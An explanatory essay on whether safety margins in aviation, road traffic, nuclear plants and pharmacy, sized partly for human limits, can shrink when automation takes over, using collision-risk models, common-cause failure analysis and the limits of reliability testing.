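# Removing safety margins built around human limitations when machines take over

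## What safety margins are for and how human limits set their size

A safety margin is the distance, time, capacity or extra check that people keep between normal operation and harm. Drivers leave a gap behind the car in front, air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart, ships carry lifeboats that nobody expects to use, and pharmacists read through a doctor's prescription before handing over the medicine. Regulators and engineers sized many of these margins partly to allow for people, who react slowly, steer imprecisely, get tired and overlook things. Machines now do some of this work better than people do, so there is a case for flying aircraft closer together, shortening gaps on the road, keeping less equipment idle and repeating fewer checks. But a gap that allowed for a slow driver also allowed for a burst tyre, which can still happen when a machine is driving.

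Engineers distinguish safety margins from safety factors. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) describes a safety factor as a multiplier, so a bridge with a factor of 2 can bear twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. A margin is a fixed added amount, such as a minimum distance between aircraft.

### The four forms of margin

The most visible safety margin is distance. US air traffic controllers must keep two aircraft at the same height at least three nautical miles (5.6 km) apart near an airport radar, and at least five nautical miles apart farther out. The smallest distance allowed is called the separation minimum.

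Other margins consist of time. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* advises British drivers to stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle ahead on fast roads. Traffic engineers use a similar measure called headway, the time between one vehicle and the next passing a point. Nuclear plants have a much longer margin, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls the grace period. This is how long a safety function holds without any action by staff, typically between 20 minutes and 12 hours. Designers include it explicitly to give staff time to think.

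Reserve capacity is capacity that stands idle until something fails or demand jumps. Examples include a car's spare wheel and a ship's lifeboats. The builders of the *Titanic* divided its hull into sixteen compartments, four of which could flood without danger. Hansson recounts that people therefore believed the ship was unsinkable, and that it sailed with lifeboats for only about half of those on board.

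The pharmacist provides the fourth form, a second check: a review of the same work by another person or machine before it takes effect.

A safety margin can be measured in distance or time. At 70 miles per hour, a two-second gap is about 63 metres. In an emergency, the time is usually what matters. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) expresses the margin as the time available before a collision minus the time controllers need to notice a failure and recover. Automation can affect both. Closer spacing shortens the time available, and controllers who have lost practice or no longer have a clear picture of the traffic need longer to recover. The Council described its curve for recovery time as plausible but hypothetical, and the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

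### The human share

Reaction time is the obvious human limit on how closely a driver can follow another vehicle. *How Much Is Too Much?* (2025), a paper on detecting risky driving, cites earlier research that found a crash is unlikely as long as the headway is at least the following driver's reaction time. If so, a machine that reacts faster could follow more closely.

Reaction time depends heavily on what the person was doing, though. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) measured how long people took to respond when an automated car handed control back to them. They took 2.63 seconds on average, already longer than the two-second gap, even though the experimenters had told them what would happen and what to do. That time covers only pulling a trigger to take control, before any braking or swerving. The comparison is rough because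 a handover request differs from brake lights ahead, but a gap that suits someone who is driving may well be too short for someone who was sitting back.

Human reaction time is also hard to measure in real traffic. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) points out that there is often no clear moment from which to start timing. A car ahead may slow a little, drift, and gradually become a danger. Anyone who wants to subtract human reaction time from a safety margin has to determine that time first.

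Imprecise control is the next limit, and for airways there is a formula. To set their width, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) combined three errors: that of the radio beacon on the ground (g), that of the aircraft's navigation equipment and display (a), and that of the pilot in following the course (p). It took the square root of the sum of their squares:

total error = √(g² + a² + p²)

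The airway then had to be wide enough to contain an aircraft 95% of the time. If, for example, the pilot's error and the two other errors are independent and each is one mile, the total is 1.73 miles. An autopilot that follows the course perfectly reduces the total to 1.41 miles. Removing the pilot's error therefore narrows the allowance by only 18%, so a margin does not necessarily shrink in proportion to the human error removed.

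Lapses are harder to put in a formula. *Understanding human failure*, a guidance sheet for workplaces, explains that slips of action and lapses of memory occur in very familiar tasks, even among the most experienced people. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, therefore warns companies against relying on training to prevent them. It also warns against assuming that an operator will always be present, detect a problem and act at once. Oxfordshire County Council's road safety advice lists tiredness and distraction among the things that lengthen a car's stopping distance.

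Attention is limited too. In *From Fly-by-Wire to Drive-by-Wire*, Stanton and Marsden describe three ways a driver's attention can fail. The driver may concentrate on a device in the car and miss what is happening on the road, be distracted by something sudden such as a warning sound, or have too many tasks at once. Their aviation example is the loss of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami in December 1972. The autopilot had disconnected, apparently by accident, and the aircraft began to descend. Three crew members and a fourth person in the cockpit were busy diagnosing a minor fault, and none of them noticed the descent in time.

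### What else the same margin absorbs

Besides factors to do with the driver, Oxfordshire lists worn tyres, poor brakes, bad weather and a bad road surface as things that lengthen the stopping distance. The two-second rule covers all of these with one number, and nobody has divided the two seconds into a part for the driver and a part for the tyres.

Safety factors in engineering also cover a mixture of human error and other sources of failure. Hansson gives the standard list of five things they compensate for: loads higher than foreseen, materials worse than foreseen, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Better automation may reduce human error, but it doesn't remove the unknown failure mechanisms and may add others.

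Written rules seldom help to separate the parts of a safety margin. *Margin of Safety Definition and Examples Used in Safety Basis Documents* notes that the US federal rule on nuclear safety management uses the term "margin of safety" without defining it. If a regulator has never defined the margin, an operator will struggle to show which part of it has become unnecessary.

### How the separation standards for aircraft arose

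The origins of safety margins are best documented in aviation, where an FAA advisory group studied them. The FAA's *Separation Standards Working Group Final Report* (2006) concluded that most separation standards were based on judgement, extrapolation from past experience and limited analysis, with no consistent philosophy.

Over the North Atlantic, aircraft on parallel tracks flew 120 miles apart. The airlines' international association chose that distance in 1954 because a four-engined propeller aircraft flying at right angles to its course would cover it in half an hour. The rules for keeping aircraft three or five miles apart on radar came from how the controller's screen looked, since there had to be "green in between" the two blips. Runway spacing had a somewhat firmer basis. In 1962 the FAA recorded how far aircraft strayed sideways on their approaches to Chicago O'Hare, and it used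 those data to require that parallel runways be 5,000 feet apart for independent landings in cloud. It cut this to 4,300 feet in 1974, after analysts argued that navigation errors had become smaller.

The group also listed the factor that controlled each minimum. A selection:

| Situation | Minimum | Controlling factor |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side over the ocean | 60–120 nautical miles | Navigation accuracy without radar |
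| One above the other, above 29,000 feet | 1,000 or 2,000 feet | Accuracy of altimeters |
| En route over the US, far from the radar | 5 nautical miles | Radar resolution and update rate |
| Landing behind a heavy aircraft | 4–6 nautical miles | Wake turbulence |
| Independent landings on parallel runways | Runways 3,000–4,300 feet apart, depending on equipment | Recovery from a blunder; radar and landing-beam resolution |

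Most of these are properties of instruments or of air. Some of the figures include human limits without listing them separately. Navigation accuracy, for example, includes how well the pilot holds a course. Only the last row, the blunder, sounds like human error, and even that may have a mechanical cause. It is a sudden 30-degree turn towards the other runway by an aircraft whose pilot does not, or cannot, respond to the controller. After more than forty years of such landings, the FAA had no official data on how often this happens or why.

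The FAA group believed that missing data had made the standards too cautious. Its task was to look for ways to reduce separations, and an airline representative chaired it, so its opinion deserves some skepticism. But it pointed out that the disasters predicted by simple probability calculations had not occurred. Among the reasons it gave were pessimistic assumptions about navigation error, pilots who kept extra distance from known obstacles, and cross-checks that caught large deviations. The people whose limitations made the margins necessary had therefore also been adding to them. Automation that removes pilots' errors may also remove their extra caution.

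Views differ on how far a margin should guard against things that nobody can quantify. The group held that "diabolical" threats, such as an aircraft that manoeuvres to make a collision as likely as possible, should not determine a standard. Hansson takes nearly the opposite position. He imagines a ship that a risk analysis shows to be practically unsinkable, so that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life saved. He argues that a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson accept probability calculations as a complement to safety factors, useful for tasks such as setting priorities.

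Hansson is right that a calculation cannot correct for its own mistakes, but his argument doesn't establish how large a margin should be. It supports a 120-mile gap as much as a 20-mile one. The FAA group wanted to collect data on blunders, which would provide a size, but only for the kinds of blunders already recorded.

### Ways of failing

Whether a reduced margin is still large enough depends on how failures combine. The IAEA counts a component as failed once it can no longer function within its acceptance criteria, even if nobody needs it at the time, so a backup can fail months before anyone finds out.

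Independent failures have separate causes, as when a radar centre's main computer breaks down because of a worn part and its backup develops an unrelated fault the same day. The probability of both is the product of two small probabilities, which is why a backup seems to add so much safety. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several components or machines at once. For example, a power cut can stop both computers. The IAEA's list of causes also includes design flaws, manufacturing flaws and maintenance errors. The usual remedy is diversity, meaning backups that differ in maker or working principle. Common-cause failures matter a great deal for automation because ten thousand cars with the same software can make the same mistake in the same minute, which ten thousand drivers rarely do.

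Errors are correlated when two or more checkers or machines make them on the same cases more often than chance would produce. If two checkers each miss one fault in ten independently, both will miss one in a hundred. If they find the same faults difficult, both may miss nearly one in ten, and the second check adds almost nothing. The four people in the Miami cockpit did not provide four independent checks on the altitude. Rank can have a similar effect. The National Research Council describes a trainee controller who notices a senior colleague's error but is reluctant to question it.

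An unmodelled failure is one that the calculation behind the margin leaves out. The Council's example is a construction worker whose mechanical digger cut the power supply to the radar control facility for New York. The Council doubted that any analyst would have foreseen this, let alone estimated its probability. Software also produces such failures. In 1994 an Airbus A330 crashed at Toulouse during a simulated engine failure. Its autopilot had computed a climb profile moments earlier and kept to it as though both engines were still giving full power. Testing catches only some of these cases, because software that works for two similar inputs may still fail for one in between.

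Reversion means going back to the larger margin when the automation degrades or its conditions no longer hold. A simple example is the three-mile radar rule, under which the minimum returns to five miles once a single radar no longer observes both aircraft. Reversion is possible only if someone or something notices the change and there is room to move the aircraft apart again.

### Leaving a margin alone, shrinking it, or making it vary

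Better equipment does not change a margin by itself. In the 1980s the FAA deployed radars ten times as accurate as the old ones, but at first it kept the same separation minima. Capacity can still increase under an unchanged minimum. Controllers space aircraft somewhat wider than the rule requires so that normal variation does not cause a violation, and more precise control can reduce that extra spacing.

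A regulator can also shrink the margin. The FAA later allowed three-mile spacing out to 60 miles from the newer radars, up from 40. On final approach, it cut the spacing from three miles to two and a half for some pairs of aircraft, provided that landing aircraft cleared the runway within 50 seconds on average. It also required a clear, dry runway at first, but dropped that condition after measurements showed that aircraft took about as long to clear a wet one. This second change was based on measured runway times and on experience of pilots landing closer together in clear weather, and had little to do with automation.

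A margin can also vary with conditions. Drivers already adjust theirs crudely: The Highway Code advises at least double the dry-road gap on wet roads and up to ten times that gap on ice. A machine that measures grip or wind continuously could adjust much more finely. In 2006 the FAA and NASA were studying whether controllers could set the spacing behind large aircraft according to how the wind moves the wake. But a varying margin depends on accurate measurement, because a car that mistakes ice for wet asphalt will follow too closely.

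The FAA group expected that, as navigation, surveillance and communication improved, separation standards would depend more on the need to survive system failures than on ordinary variation in performance. Evidence on any particular margin therefore has to show how much of it was there for the person being replaced, and whether the rest is large enough for the machine's possible failures, including those nobody has identified and those that affect many machines at once.

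## The calculation behind a smaller margin and where it breaks

The argument for shrinking a margin starts from a risk that people already accept. In some fields, regulators set this risk as a target level of safety, an accident rate that the system must not exceed, and then choose a margin that meets it. If a machine replaces the pilot or driver and makes smaller errors, a smaller margin will meet the same target. Keeping the old margin adds safety beyond the target, but nobody has compared its cost with other uses of the money.

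Keeping a safety margin can have serious drawbacks. If aircraft approach a runway at 150 knots, three nautical miles apart, one lands every 72 seconds, or 50 an hour. At two and a half miles apart, 60 can land each hour, and fewer aircraft burn fuel while waiting. Idle generators and second checks also cost money, and a pharmacist who rechecks a machine's accurate work has less time for patients. Keeping a margin can even lead to more deaths if the same money would save more people elsewhere. Hansson concedes this about the lifeboats on his imaginary unsinkable ship, though he would fit them anyway.

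Some human work is so error-prone that even a mediocre machine would improve on it. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) use the example of surgery, arguing that a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk, partly because it could operate where human surgeons cannot. Requiring such a robot to be as reliable as an airliner's controls would leave patients with the more dangerous human surgeon.

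### Halving the error and the margin

Suppose two aircraft fly side by side, and one pilot's sideways errors follow a bell curve. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1 unit, so about 68% of errors are smaller than 1 unit and 95% are smaller than 2. The margin is 5 units, and an accident happens if the pilot strays farther than that towards the other aircraft. Errors in the opposite direction do no harm, so only one end of the curve counts. The chance of an accident is about 2.9 in 10 million for each exposure, meaning each time the two aircraft fly side by side.

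Now suppose an autopilot halves the standard deviation to 0.5. The chance of an accident depends on the margin divided by the standard deviation, which was 5 ÷ 1 = 5. A margin of 2.5 gives the same ratio, 2.5 ÷ 0.5 = 5, so the aircraft can fly twice as close together with the same risk of 2.9 in 10 million. Real calculations, such as Reich's collision model for aircraft on parallel tracks, have more terms, but smaller errors still reduce the spacing needed.

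The calculation gives the same answer for any distribution of errors, including a bell curve, as long as automation halves every error, large or small. That condition usually fails. An autopilot removes the pilot's everyday deviations from course, but a rudder can still jam, and the autopilot's own software may contain a defect. Structural engineers similarly distinguish ordinary variation from gross error. Thorburn and MacArthur, writing about building codes, considered gross error in design or construction the greatest risk to public safety.

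Suppose that a machine fault occurs once in a million exposures, and that the sideways error during a fault has a standard deviation of 3. With the old margin of 5, the autopilot's ordinary errors would have to reach ten standard deviations to cause an accident, which practically never happens. During a fault, an error has to reach only 5 ÷ 3 = 1.67 standard deviations, which happens about 4.8% of the time. Multiplying one in a million by 4.8% gives about 0.5 accidents in 10 million exposures. Even counting these faults, the automated aircraft is six times as safe as the piloted one.

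With the halved margin, ordinary errors contribute 2.9 in 10 million, as they did for the pilot. An error during a fault now has to reach only 0.83 standard deviations (2.5 ÷ 3). About 20% of errors during faults do, which adds 2.0 in 10 million. The total is 4.9 in 10 million, ten times the risk with the old margin and 70% more than with the pilot.

The comparison slightly favors the pilot, because the pilot's figure doesn't include faults. If the same rudder could jam with a pilot at the controls, the original risk was about 3.3 in 10 million, and the halved margin is still riskier than that, but by a smaller amount.

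How much worse depends entirely on the fault. The table gives the expected number of accidents in 10 million exposures under several assumptions, and includes a margin of 3 for comparison. The pilot's expected number of accidents, without faults, is 2.9.

| Assumed machine fault | Margin 5 | Margin 3 | Margin 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.01 | 2.9 |
| Once in 10 million, deviation 3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 3.1 |
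| Once in a million, deviation 3 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Once in 100,000, deviation 3 | 4.8 | 16 | 23 |
| Once in a million, deviation 1 | 0.0 | 0.02 | 2.9 |
| Once in a million, deviation 10 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |

If the fault is rare or mild, halving the margin does little harm. If the fault happens once in 100,000 exposures, the automated aircraft is more dangerous than the piloted one even at the old spacing, and the remedy is a better autopilot. A very violent fault, with a deviation of 10, mostly overwhelms the margin whatever the margin's size, so halving it raises the fault's contribution only from 3.1 to 4.0. The margin matters most for medium-sized faults, which usually stay within a gap of 5 but often exceed a gap of 2.5.

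Judging by the column for a margin of 3, the trouble seems to come less from shrinking the margin than from shrinking it as far as the simple calculation allows. Halving the margin uses the whole improvement for closer spacing and leaves no allowance for the fault. Cutting it to 3 instead gives up a fifth of the saving in distance, and in the main example the risk is then little more than half the pilot's.

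In practice, nobody would know which row of the table applied. The fault in the main example raises the autopilot's overall standard deviation from 0.5 to about 0.50001, which no survey of flight paths would detect. If engineers recorded 100,000 exposures, there would be a 90% chance that the fault never occurred.

### When machines fail together

The example so far treats each exposure separately, which leaves out common-cause failures. Nuclear engineers have long had to estimate these, because a reactor's safety depends on its backup pumps and generators. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, includes a simple way to do this, the beta-factor model. It splits the chance Q that a component fails into two parts:

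Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

The first part covers failures from the component's own causes. The second covers common-cause failures, which in this model disable every component in the group. If β is 5%, one in twenty of a component's failures has a common cause. Raising β doesn't change how reliable each component is, because Q stays the same, but more of their failures happen at the same time.

Take two backup pumps that each fail once in 1,000 attempts to start them. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million attempts. With a β of 5%, a shared cause disables both about 50 times in a million, so the backup is some fifty times less dependable than it looked. A third identical pump would reduce the risk by only about 2%. (The same problem arises when two people or machines check the same work.)

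The beta-factor model is crude, since a real cause may disable two pumps out of three. For its own risk models, the NRC prefers the alpha-factor model, which uses records of past failures to estimate how often one, two or more components in a group fail at once. The handbook keeps the beta-factor model for cases where such records are scarce, as they usually are for new automation, or where a simpler approach will do. NRC staff warn that uncertainties in the modelling can also lead analysts to overestimate common-cause failures.

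Failures with a common cause can make very large losses far more likely without changing the average loss. Suppose a company runs 10,000 driverless taxis, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking down on a given day, so that on average one breaks down each day. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance of more than ten in one day is about 1 in 100 million, so ten tow trucks are a generous reserve.

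Now let β be 10%. Breakdowns from the taxis' own causes fall to 0.9 a day on average. On one day in 100,000, or about once in 270 years, a shared cause stops all 10,000 taxis, which adds 0.1 a day to the average. The average is still one breakdown a day, and the company's accounts would look the same in almost any year. But a day with more than ten breakdowns is now a thousand times as likely, and such a day will probably involve the whole fleet. The harm may also grow faster than the number of stopped vehicles, because 10,000 taxis that stop at once can block the streets that ambulances need.

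Reserve capacity is therefore particularly easy to cut too far. A manager who sizes it from the average, or from years of ordinary days, will see most of it idle and no sign of the day when even the full reserve would not be enough.

Estimating β for a new system is difficult because shared failures may be too rare to observe. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider having separate teams write the same program, so that the other versions can outvote a faulty one. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in 10 billion hours. If the true rate is instead once in 10 million hours, several hundred times higher, a 100-year test would still have a better than 90% chance of showing no joint failure. The engineers might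 well conclude that the versions were independent.

### How much testing it takes

The obvious response to an unknown fault is to test the machine until it shows up. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, start from a simple formula. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Someone who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

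(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded up. To show that the fault in the example occurs less than once in a million exposures, the airline would need three million exposures without the fault. To show directly that the accident rate at the smaller margin is below the pilot's 2.9 in 10 million, the airline would need about ten million exposures without an accident.

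These numbers assume that no failures occur during the test. After a single failure, the required number of trials rises to about 4.7/p. A good machine may also fail the test by bad luck. A machine twice as reliable as the target has only a 22% chance of completing 3/p trials without a failure, and a machine must be ten times as reliable as the target to have a three-in-four chance.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a period of perfect operation. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

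t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of surviving another 1,000. To be 95% sure of the next 1,000 hours, one first needs 19,000 hours without failure. Strong beliefs from other sources can shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe before testing that the system meets the target.

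For the most critical systems, the required failure rates are too low to confirm by testing in any practical amount of time. A common requirement for airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, according to a calculation cited by Littlewood and Strigini, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system fails once in a billion ten-hour flights, engineers testing one copy would wait an average of more than a million years to see the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

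Fixing faults as they appear can take far too long. Butler and Finelli looked at a program whose chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They extended the trend and calculated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the airliner standard, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a military-style command and control system, where a roughly twelvefold increase in running time raised the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. Faults that often cause failures show up early and get repaired, which leaves those that rarely do. In some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

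Testing can show whether a machine is safer than the person it replaces if that person has a high failure rate. If surgeons seriously harm one patient in 100 during some operation, then 300 operations by a robot without such harm would be good evidence that the robot is safer. Testing can also work for systems that make decisions slowly in use but can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that 1.3 years of testing at ten inputs a second could show that a system with one input a day meets the airliner standard. They doubted that this would help much in practice, because slower systems usually need more computing time for each input and someone has to determine whether each answer is right.

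Tests also have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers cannot use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. Shrinking a margin changes the environment, for instance by putting aircraft closer to each other's wakes. A long accident-free record at the old margin may also be poor evidence of safety at the new one. In the example, of every 100 faults, about five would cause an accident at a margin of 5 and about twenty at a margin of 2.5. The other fifteen cause no accident at the old margin, so an operator who counts only accidents will never know about them. Recording the size of every deviation gives the operator a chance to notice them.

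Other evidence, such as the developer's record with earlier systems, does not easily fill the gap either. If someone starts with no opinion about the developer and sees that all ten of its earlier systems succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 92% chance that the next one will too. That is encouraging, but the remaining 8% chance of failure is far above one in a billion.

Mathematical proof avoids the need for millions of trials, and computer-checked proofs have become far more powerful since 1993. But as Littlewood and Strigini note, a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings. If the description leaves out ice on a sensor, the proof doesn't cover that case. Other branches of engineering use a margin to cover such mismatches between the description and the world.

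*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing for software, but that another part of the standard acknowledges that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

### Safety factors or calculated probabilities

If the decisive probabilities are so hard to establish, engineers can reasonably question whether to base margins on them. The alternative is the older practice of applying a fixed safety factor or margin and accepting that the remaining risk isn't known exactly.

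The same fixed safety factor can allow very different risks. Suppose two kinds of beam can each bear 1.5 times their load on average. The standard deviation of strength is 10% of the load for the first kind and 20% for the second. If both follow a bell curve, about 2.9 in 10 million of the first kind will break, compared with 6 in 1,000 of the second. A rule that prescribes 1.5 for both wastes steel on one or endangers people on the other. Probabilistic design would put the steel where it reduces the risk most. By the same reasoning, a precise autopilot should need less spacing than an imprecise pilot.

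Supporters of probabilistic design argue that it can also account for uncertainties that lack good statistics, which critics say it ignores. In the Bayesian version, a probability can express an engineer's degree of belief, so the calculation can include doubts about the theory or the data. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, says that this approach should in principle cover all the uncertainties, but that engineers in practice still use other safety concepts alongside it, such as designing structures to be robust.

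One reason is that the calculation is least reliable for large, rare errors, which are the ones the margin is meant to cover. Hansson notes that engineers often have too few test results to tell which of two curves describes a material's strength. The curves may nearly coincide in the middle but differ greatly at the extremes. For example, the pilot's errors might follow a double exponential curve, which is more sharply peaked than a bell curve with the same standard deviation. About 94% of errors would then be smaller than 2 units instead of 95%, a difference that is hard to notice. But the chance of exceeding a margin of 5 units would rise from 2.9 in 10 million to about 4 in 10,000, roughly 1,500 times as high.

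Dangers that don't appear in any curve are a worse problem. Doorn and Hansson conclude that most applications involve too much uncertainty for a risk assessment to provide an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

Hansson gives the example of Sweden's plan for nuclear waste. Engineers would seal the waste in copper canisters, surround these with clay, and bury them deep in rock. He says the usual probabilistic standards would not require all these barriers. But if the copper fails for a reason that nobody thought of, the clay may still hold the waste. He acknowledges that the extra barriers may also be there to address public opposition, so the plan may not reflect engineering judgement alone.

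Safety factors can also create false confidence. Thorburn and MacArthur thought that too much emphasis on them disguised the real risk of failure. A factor of 1.5 on the load offers little protection if the builder has left out the reinforcement.

Engineers can make a beam stronger than it needs to be because they know what stresses it and a slightly larger load has only a slightly larger effect. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually lacks both properties. It fails on particular combinations of events, and there is no general way to make a program 1.5 times as strong. A margin against software faults therefore has to lie largely outside the software, in distance, time, spare equipment or an independent check, all of which better automation seems to make unnecessary.

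Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, offer a more modest defence of fixed rules as methods for reaching decisions with incomplete information, not definitions of the right decision. On this view, a driver who keeps two seconds behind the car in front need not believe that this is the ideal gap. The rule is useful because the driver can apply it at once. Showing that another gap would be better therefore doesn't show that drivers would do better without the rule. But this defence is weaker for a machine, which can apply a more complicated rule just as easily.

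The main objection to a margin against the unknown is that it has no natural stopping point. In the example with the one-in-a-million fault, the automated aircraft have a risk of about 0.5 in 10 million at a margin of 5. Widening the margin to 6 would cut the risk to 0.2 in 10 million, and a margin of 7 would cut it to 0.1. Each step removes more than half of the remaining risk but never all of it.

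One option is to keep the existing margin, because it has years of experience behind it and a smaller one does not. This is a good reason for caution, since the old margin has proved sufficient in failures that nobody had modelled. But those failures came from people and older machines. New software may fail in ways the old margin has never been tested against, so that margin could be either too large or too small. The decision also has to take into account how much a margin restricts operations. Lifeboats take up a little deck space, whereas doubling the distance between landing aircraft would roughly halve the number a runway can handle.

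Doorn and Hansson note that probability calculations remain useful for comparing the effects of safety measures. The table above allows such a comparison even though nobody knows which row is correct. In every row but one, raising the margin from 2.5 to 3 removes more risk than raising it from 3 to 5. The exception is the row with the most frequent fault, where the autopilot should not be flying at any of these margins.

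## Collision-risk models and the spacing of aircraft

Aviation regulators used a collision-risk model to halve the vertical distance between cruising airliners. P. G. Reich, a British analyst, published the original method in 1966 to study spacing over the North Atlantic. He treated each aircraft as a box with the length, width and height of an airliner. Two aircraft collide if their boxes overlap lengthwise, sideways and vertically at the same moment, so the risk depends on how often these overlaps coincide.

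### Reich's model step by step

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, gives a worked example of a collision-risk model in its *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012). In the example, aircraft fly in opposite directions on the same route, with 1,000 feet between adjacent levels.

The calculation starts with exposure, meaning how often aircraft pass each other, overlapping lengthwise. ICAO assumed 2.5 passings per flight hour, which left room for traffic to grow.

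The two aircraft may still miss each other sideways, because navigation errors put them to the left or right of the route. ICAO assumed that these errors have a standard deviation of 550 metres and that an aircraft is 45 metres wide. If the errors follow a double exponential curve, then

chance of sideways overlap = 45 / (√2 × 550) ≈ 0.058

In other words, about one passing in 17 puts one aircraft directly above the other. They collide only if errors in height have also used up the 1,000 feet between them. ICAO limited the chance of this to 1.7 in 100 million. Multiplying the three numbers gives the risk:

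2.5 × 0.058 × 0.000000017 ≈ 0.0000000025

This is 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. ICAO counts a collision as two accidents because it involves two aircraft. The full model also has terms for the aircraft's speeds, but they hardly affect the result.

ICAO first chose a target level of safety of 2.5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, then worked out how accurately aircraft had to keep their height to meet it. The target is a judgement about tolerable risk, informed by accident statistics. The countries that studied the question had proposed targets between 1 and 10 per billion. Most of them projected past accident rates forward to about the year 2000, assumed some improvement, and assigned part of the total to errors in height. Others adjusted the target until the expected time between collisions seemed acceptable.

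The target of 2.5 covers only errors in measuring and holding height. Regulators later adopted a target of 5 per billion for collisions after a loss of vertical separation from any cause, including mistakes by pilots and controllers. At the North Atlantic's present traffic, that target equals about one fatal accident in 83 years.

### From 2,000 feet to 1,000

In 1960 ICAO doubled the vertical separation minimum from 1,000 to 2,000 feet for aircraft above 29,000 feet, because altimeters measure air pressure and become less accurate the higher an aircraft flies. Human error had little to do with the change. ICAO chose the 29,000-foot boundary mainly because of how high the aircraft of the time could fly.

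Fuel shortages in the 1970s made the wide spacing expensive because fewer aircraft could fly at fuel-efficient heights. Several countries began studies in 1982, and in 1988 an ICAO panel concluded that a spacing of 1,000 feet was technically feasible. It came into use over the North Atlantic in March 1997. Emma Kelly reported in FlightGlobal that 41 European and North African states adopted it on 24 January 2002 and expected 20% more capacity by the summer. The change raised the number of flight levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet from seven to thirteen.

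If the pilot or autopilot fails to hold the assigned level, the altimeter and the controller's screen both show the deviation. An error in the altimeter itself is harder to notice. If it reads 200 feet too high, the autopilot will hold the aircraft 200 feet too low, and the controller will still see the assigned level because the transponder transmits the altimeter's reading.

An error that machines share can be harmless when only the difference between them matters, as with some altimeter errors. Air pressure changes with the weather, so an aircraft flying at a constant pressure level may climb or sink by hundreds of feet over a long flight. Nearby aircraft climb and sink with it, so the distance between them stays nearly the same.

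Nobody can directly observe enough flights to confirm a chance of 1.7 in 100 million. ICAO therefore set limits on smaller errors as well, which are easier to measure:

| Error in height | Must be rarer than |
|---|---|
| More than 300 feet | 2 in 1,000 |
| More than 500 feet | 3.5 in a million |
| More than 650 feet | 1.6 in 10 million |
| Between 950 and 1,050 feet | 1.7 in 100 million |

These limits allow for many more large errors than a bell curve would. A bell curve that just met the 300-foot limit would produce errors of more than 650 feet only about twice in 100 billion, thousands of times less often than ICAO permits. The calculation therefore includes rare, large faults like those that made the halved margin unsafe in the earlier autopilot example.

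To fly at the reduced spacing, an aircraft needs two altitude-measuring systems, a device that holds its height automatically, and an alarm for deviations from that height. Crews compare the altimeters every hour. If no two agree within 200 feet, the crew must tell the controller.

Regulators also use ground stations, or portable satellite-navigation units on board, to measure an aircraft's true height and compare it with the true height of its assigned pressure level. This can reveal altimeter errors that nobody in the cockpit or control room would notice. Before the North Atlantic change became permanent, monitors had measured about 80% of the expected fleet. ICAO considered such wide coverage necessary because even a few aircraft with bad altimeters would make the whole system less safe.

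Under the rule, controllers must also give more room to aircraft that have trouble holding height in turbulence, and they may suspend 1,000-foot spacing throughout an area. Returning to 2,000 feet removes six of the thirteen levels, so it works best when traffic is light or controllers have a forecast to plan with.

### Ladkin's objection

ICAO's calculation assumes that controllers have assigned the correct heights and that only altimeters and height-keeping can go wrong. It leaves out turbulence, emergency descents, misunderstood instructions and pilots' manoeuvres in response to collision-avoidance alarms. ICAO acknowledged these omissions and told regional authorities to ensure that the other risks did not increase. It reasoned that such events happen equally often whatever the separation minimum.

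These errors may remain as frequent as before, but their consequences may change. A gust that lifts an aircraft by 900 feet is much more dangerous when the next level is 1,000 feet away than when it is 2,000 feet away. Other errors, such as a controller sending an aircraft to a level that another one already occupies, are equally dangerous at either spacing.

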